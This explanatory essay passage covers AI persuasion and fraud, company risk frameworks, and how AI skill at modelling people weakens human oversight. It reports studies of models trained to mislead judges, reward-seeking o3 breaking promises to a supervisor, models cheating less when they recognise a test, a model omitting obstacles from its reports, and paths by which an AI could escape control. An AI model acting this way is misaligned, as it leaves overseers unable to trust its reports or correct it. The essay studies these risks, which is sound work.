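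*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found two small models among the best persuaders, Qwen3-32b and QwQ-32b, each with 32 billion parameters. Each model tested had to talk a simulated voter into supporting or opposing something, and nearly all succeeded more than half the time. But the voter was always OpenAI's o4-mini, so the result may reflect what persuades o4-mini more than what persuades people.

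Low cost can make manipulation profitable even if the AI is no more convincing than a person. In an invented example, a fraudster sends a million texts. One per cent of the recipients (10,000 people) reply, and one per cent of those (100 people) eventually pay £500 each, which brings in £50,000. If each conversation costs £10 in wages, the scam loses £50,000. If an AI handles each conversation for 10 pence, the scam makes £49,000. A fraudster needs only a few very trusting people, so the AI's average persuasive effect is a poor guide to this danger.

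AI can also talk to the same person again and again. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each adds 12.9 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total just after each conversation would level off at

12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 21.5 points,

and it would fall to 8.6 just before the next. A single conversation would leave about 5 points after a month. The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, since people in the quiz experiment followed Claude less as the questions went on. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that longer and more personal interaction tends to make AI more persuasive.

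### Why real audiences may be harder to move

Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) acknowledge in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that few people may be willing to have a long political conversation with an AI outside a paid experiment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that distributing a message often costs more than producing it, so cheaper text reduces only part of a campaign's costs. People may also be more careful when a mistake would have consequences for them. Propagandists were also effective before they had AI. In one experiment the report covers, AI-written propaganda shifted opinions by 21 points, while real covert propaganda written by people shifted them by 23.

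Rivals can use the same tools. If two campaigns had equally persuasive chatbots and reached the same voters, their effects on the result would roughly cancel out. Voters could still end up worse informed, because making a model more persuasive tends to make it less accurate.

These doubts apply most to campaigns that try to reach strangers. They are weaker for AI companions and general assistants, because users start those conversations themselves and may never consult a rival. They hardly apply to fraud, because the criminal can ignore everyone who loses interest.

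### Elections, fraud and companions in 2025 and 2026

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some voters used AI to research their ballots and even to decide whom to vote for. McQue describes chatbots that recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions, even if nobody intends it.

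Campaigns were more cautious. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, they experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. None of these accounts shows how many votes AI changed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies' own investigations of covert influence operations found little sign that people widely shared the material. Fact-checking systems classify as AI-generated only about 1 per cent of the social media content flagged as misleading. These findings are good evidence that successful AI propaganda is not widespread in public posts, but weak evidence about private conversations, which outsiders cannot see or flag.

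Fraud provides clearer evidence of deliberate use. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. Attacks that exploit people's identities rose by 32 per cent in the first half of 2025, and AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, according to the report. How much it contributed is unknown, partly because embarrassed victims often tell nobody. A cloned voice also needs little social modelling to work, because a mother who thinks she hears her son asking for help fills in most of the story herself.

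Companion apps have tens of millions of users. Some have become emotionally dependent or developed delusions, and some have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, though investigations into these cases continue. Cause and effect are hard to separate because lonely or unwell people may be more likely to seek out a companion. But several studies have found that products optimized to keep users engaged can foster dependence, so a company could cause this kind of harm just by rewarding whatever brings people back.

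Companies have also begun to put sponsored content into chatbot conversations and to use AI sales agents. The same skills can help customers. One study estimated that complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. Overall, the report concludes that people are using AI to influence others, but that little systematic evidence shows AI manipulation is widespread or works better than manipulation by humans.

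### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the rules it follows for severe risks from new models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. A slow drift in public opinion would most clearly fail the last one, although someone who has sent her savings to a fraudster may never get them back.

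Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts disagreed about the decision. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni called it a mistake. An unnamed safety researcher found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before a model's release. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the danger will not stay mundane and reversible as AI improves.

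OpenAI now relies on limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, investigations of misuse, and published rules for how its models should behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The autumn 2026 revision left its red-line principles unchanged, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

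OpenAI brought manipulation back into its formal risk documents in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and doesn't give it the tiers of increasing danger or the estimates of likelihood and severity that it gives the other three. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand.

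The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still called the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework too in August 2026, after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Google's threshold and the European code

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction that September and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google must show that its safeguards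 reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for such a model, reasoning that manipulation causes harm more slowly than the other dangers and that society can defend itself. OpenAI's argument about remedies is similar, but OpenAI used it to decide whether to track the risk at all.

Google DeepMind has since tried to show that models can be tested for manipulation before release. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate participants in simulated investment decisions and in choices between dietary supplements. They measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and how often the tactics worked. The models used these tactics most when instructed to, and the tactics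 were least effective on health.

Success at manipulation in one area did not predict success in another. A single score for manipulation would therefore mislead, and a company that tested only investment advice could miss a danger in companionship. Google DeepMind has used the method to test Gemini 3 Pro, but it warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

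The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. This is why the subject returned to OpenAI's documents a year after the company dropped it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

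These rules fit some kinds of manipulation better than others. OpenAI's definition mentions influence operations and election interference, and its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a million people each lost $1,000 to similar scams, their losses would reach that sum, but it is unclear whether the scams would count as one incident. Dependence on an AI companion fits even less well because it develops separately in each user.

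Monitoring after release is also limited, because a company can monitor only its own systems and would not see a fraudster running a small open model at home. Google's tests avoid that problem only for Google's models, and its framework allows it to treat a release as less risky if similar models with weaker safeguards are already available. If small open models get better at persuasion, any one company's precautions can achieve less.

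More would then depend on the social defences that Google mentions, but some of the obvious ones do not work well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as anyone else. Measures that do not require people to spot the deception look more promising. For example, if a bank delays large payments to new accounts, a woman deceived by an AI imitation of her son's voice has time to ring him, even if she does not suspect that the call was fake.

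## What would the order mean for human oversight?

Human oversight of AI relies much more on judgement than a payment delay does, since a bank can impose the delay without deciding whether a phone call was genuine. People overseeing AI read an answer, compare two drafts or review some code, then decide whether the work is good enough to use and whether the model that produced it needs more training.

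Suppose Ana asks an AI to plan how to load a van, and has a minute to check the plan before approving it. The AI can get her approval by working out where everything fits, or by predicting what will look right to her. If it is good at modelling people but poor at physical reasoning, the second way is easier. If the plan is wrong, Ana will find out when a wardrobe doesn't fit, but a mistake in a plan for a railway might take years to discover.

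### Answers that win approval

A common form of post-training directly rewards human approval. People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how this training affects the people who judge the answers.

Researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Judges had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to assess a program, which they could run on their own tests. Judges earned more for judging correctly. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers they accepted as right.

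| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests, much as the judges checked programs | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After the models were trained, judges approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. The trained models invented more plausible evidence, argued more consistently and wrote programs that were harder to read. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless.

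Approval therefore became weaker evidence of quality. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that judges accept 80 per cent of the right ones (both figures are invented). If they also accept 41 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved answer is right is

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.41) = 66 per cent.

If they accept 65 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 55 per cent, not much better than tossing a coin.

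Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story experiments had serious flaws. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model usually saw only the opening, which in about 87 per cent of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

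The researchers did not repeat the tests with human judges. The new model may also explain part of the change, because it did not show the original problem even when they shortened the stories again. However, its accuracy on the shortened stories stayed close to chance. The researchers accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

Their criticism makes the study a poor guide to ordinary training, but it also suggests that training is most likely to teach a model to persuade when the model can't learn to be right and its judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Ana's AI would be in that position if its physical reasoning lagged far enough behind its ability to model people.

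The models Wen's team trained had only 7 billion parameters, and they probably learned habits that won approval without working out what their judges were thinking. A model that can predict its judge can find such habits without being trained into each one, and it can adjust when the judge changes. Better social modelling would therefore make the problem worse, though the problem can start without it.

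### Following the grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's work is often a program or another model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

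Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented articles and memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding job in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the work.

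Researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time in the first case and 24 per cent in the second. An overseer who tested the models only when they expected a reward for honesty would have judged the late version more honest.

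The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader in a second test, about falsifying reports. On harmless questions of coding style, o3 increasingly sided with the grader during training, although the increase was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. Its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

These results come from one training run without safety training and were measured mostly on short coding tasks, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. Beliefs about the grader influenced both models more than they influenced the original models.

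Working out what an automatic grader rewards is social modelling only in a loose sense, since no person is involved. Developers can train physical reasoning with a simulator as the grader, so an AI might still learn to aim for high scores from its grader even if it became good at reasoning about objects before it became good at modelling people.

### Recognizing a test

Overseers learn less from testing a model before release if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but the newer one was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The similar scores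 are hard to interpret because a model that recognizes tests more often could score the same while behaving worse outside them.

Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of responses from the older model, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety documents that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

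Anthropic's models show a similar trend. In 43 per cent of the test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

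In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work and one artificial task, and the line was far more explicit than the clues a model would normally get.

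A model may recognize a test by inferring why someone would set up the situation, which can require social modelling. But it may also just recognize a familiar style of question. Better test recognition is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at understanding people, though it makes oversight harder in both cases.

### An AI that knows little about people

One way to keep human approval informative would be to build AI that models people as little as possible. Such an AI might reason about materials, machines or mathematics while knowing very little about the people who check its work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more practical research on this approach, alongside research on systems that do model people.

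The main example in "Thoughts on Human Models" is an AI that designs a city's public transport. Before using it, planners try it on an invented city and inspect the results. If the AI knows nothing about what planners find convincing, a design that looks good to them is probably good, since the AI had no other way to make it look good. But if the AI has a detailed model of the planners, it may have designed something to suit their judgement instead of the city, so their inspection is no longer an independent check.

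Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming errors to be more dangerous in a system that models people. A mistake that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving AI would make it fail at puzzles, but the same mistake in an AI designed to give people what they value would make it work against them, using detailed knowledge of what they care about. An AI trying to hide something could also use a model of its overseers to predict what they would overlook. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

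Human inspection of an AI's designs would not be completely reliable even if the AI knew nothing about people. If planners reject odd-looking designs and adjust the AI each time, they gradually select for versions whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges, because people inspect a design far less often than the system revises it.

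The main drawback is that such an AI would understand people's wishes less well. Planners would have to translate everything they wanted into measurements, and they would probably forget something. An AI told to minimize average journey times might leave out a slow stop outside a hospital. The separation is also hard to maintain, because any full description of a transport system's task contains information about the people it serves. Feedback from overseers would teach the AI still more about them.

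Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in computer-generated worlds to be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading models are instead trained first on human text, and many then learn from people's ratings. Even robotics has moved this way, now that general-purpose language models outperform specialized robot models at planning. Developers could still train a narrow system in simulation to pack vans or design engine parts, but they would have to do without the text from which language models learned so much about what people want.

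### Does a physical lag buy time?

If AI becomes good at modelling people first, people's judgement of its work becomes less reliable, but they keep control of the computers it runs on. These need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and until robots can maintain them, an AI trying to escape oversight would depend on people's cooperation. On this argument, a lag in AI's physical abilities gives people time to learn from its failures while they can still switch it off.

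Even an AI that knew exactly how to replace a faulty pump would need a technician if no robot could turn the bolts.

An AI that was poor at physical reasoning might still need people to maintain its hardware, but it could hire or persuade them. A technician who replaces a pump because she was given a work order is not overseeing anything, and most people who keep a data centre running never see what its computers are doing. They already do this work, so an AI wouldn't have to win their cooperation. Dependence on people limits an AI only if those people know what they are helping with and are willing to stop.

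An AI can also do much damage without a body. It can steal money or disable a hospital's records, and software already controls many pumps, lifts and power grids. According to Mowshowitz, both GPT-6.2 models met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities, the company's most serious level. A lag in physical reasoning therefore protects people better against permanently losing control of AI than against serious harm in the meantime.

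If AI became good at reasoning about the physical world while it was still poor at predicting people, it would be less able to win approval for bad work, so its overseers could trust their own judgement for longer. But once robots could maintain the computers that AI runs on, overseers would lose the control they have while AI depends on people for that work.

### How long could the interval last?

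A simple timeline shows what the available time depends on. All four assumptions are invented:

- **Social starting point:** an AI correctly predicts how its reviewers will react 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1.
- **Physical starting point:** robots can complete 20 per cent of the jobs needed to keep a data centre running, which is odds of 1 to 4.
- **Thresholds:** reviewers' approval stops being reliable, and people stop being necessary, when the respective odds reach 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.
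- **Rates:** the odds double every year on both sides.

The social odds have to double twice, from 4 to 8 to 16. The physical odds have to double six times, from ¼ to 16. If the social odds double every *s* years and the physical odds every *p* years, the interval between the thresholds is

6*p* − 2*s* years,

which is four years when both double annually. The table changes the assumptions and gives all results in years.

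| Change | Social threshold | Physical threshold | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Physical odds double every two years | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Physical odds double every six months | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Physical odds double every four months | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Social odds double every six months | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Social odds double every two years | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Social odds double every two years, physical odds every six months | 4 | 3 | −1 |
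| Physical odds double every six months once AI passes the social threshold | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hired people do the hardest jobs, so robots need odds of only 4 to 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The physical doubling time matters three times as much as the social one, because physical ability has further to improve. A negative interval means the order has reversed. For a year, robots could manage without people while reviewers could still judge AI's work fairly well.

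A longer interval is not always safer. If social progress speeds up, the interval grows from four years to five, but only because approval becomes unreliable a year earlier. People would have a year less to prepare, and robots would still reach their threshold at the same time.

People couldn't use the whole interval anyway. If they took a year to notice that approval had become unreliable and two more to introduce better checks, one of the original four years would remain. In six of the other eight cases, no time would remain.

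The last two rows quantify two objections to the argument that a lag gives people more time. An AI good enough to speed up robotics research would halve the interval, and so would one that could hire people for the difficult jobs. On the other hand, once a robot can do the work, building such robots in large numbers could add years. Researchers have not measured progress in modelling people or in physical reasoning well enough to choose between these cases.

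### When understanding people helps

Overseers have less to correct when an AI understands what they meant. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra better understands what users intend, and tested whether it would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. In the test, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorized target, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time when tested without the safeguards used in the released product.

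Better understanding may not be the whole reason, since OpenAI had also worked on the model's alignment. Evaluation awareness also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes it is being tested on whether it stays within its limits has a reason to stay within them during the test.

A model can also be good at predicting a grader but bad at understanding a user. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, but has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the experiments with o3, where the late version often correctly identified what OpenAI's leadership wanted and followed the grader anyway. Better social modelling helps oversight only if the model is trained to use it for the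 people it serves.

The same skill could help protect people from manipulation. An AI that understands its user might warn him that a message plays on his fears, or that an argument leaves out something he would want to know. AI already checks facts well enough that researchers relied on it in the persuasion experiments.

Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal state to detect misleading work. It identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but it did little better than chance on a program-writing model that had become misleading through approval training. Overseers who test their detectors only on models deliberately trained to deceive could therefore trust them too much.

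### Checks that do not depend on persuasion

Some work can be checked without anyone having to judge whether it is convincing. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so a persuasive explanation can't get a faulty step accepted. Mathematicians could accept OpenAI's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem without trusting an AI's account of its own reasoning. This kind of oversight does not weaken as AI gets better at social modelling.

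Wen's team found a similar advantage in training. When they rewarded a model for being right rather than seeming right, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Such training requires a reliable way to determine what is right, which most of the work people give to AI lacks, unlike the team's test questions.

A model trained on an incomplete check can still learn the wrong thing. The programming model learned to pass two simple tests, but many of its programs failed the full set. Reviewers also have to confirm that a formal check covers what they care about, because a valid proof can establish something slightly different from what they wanted to know.

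An advantage of physical work is that mistakes eventually show up in the results, and a simulator can often reveal them sooner. A simulator could confirm that everything Ana owns fits in the van before anyone lifts a box. But it would test whether the bed comes out first only if someone, or an AI that understood her well enough, had thought to include that test.
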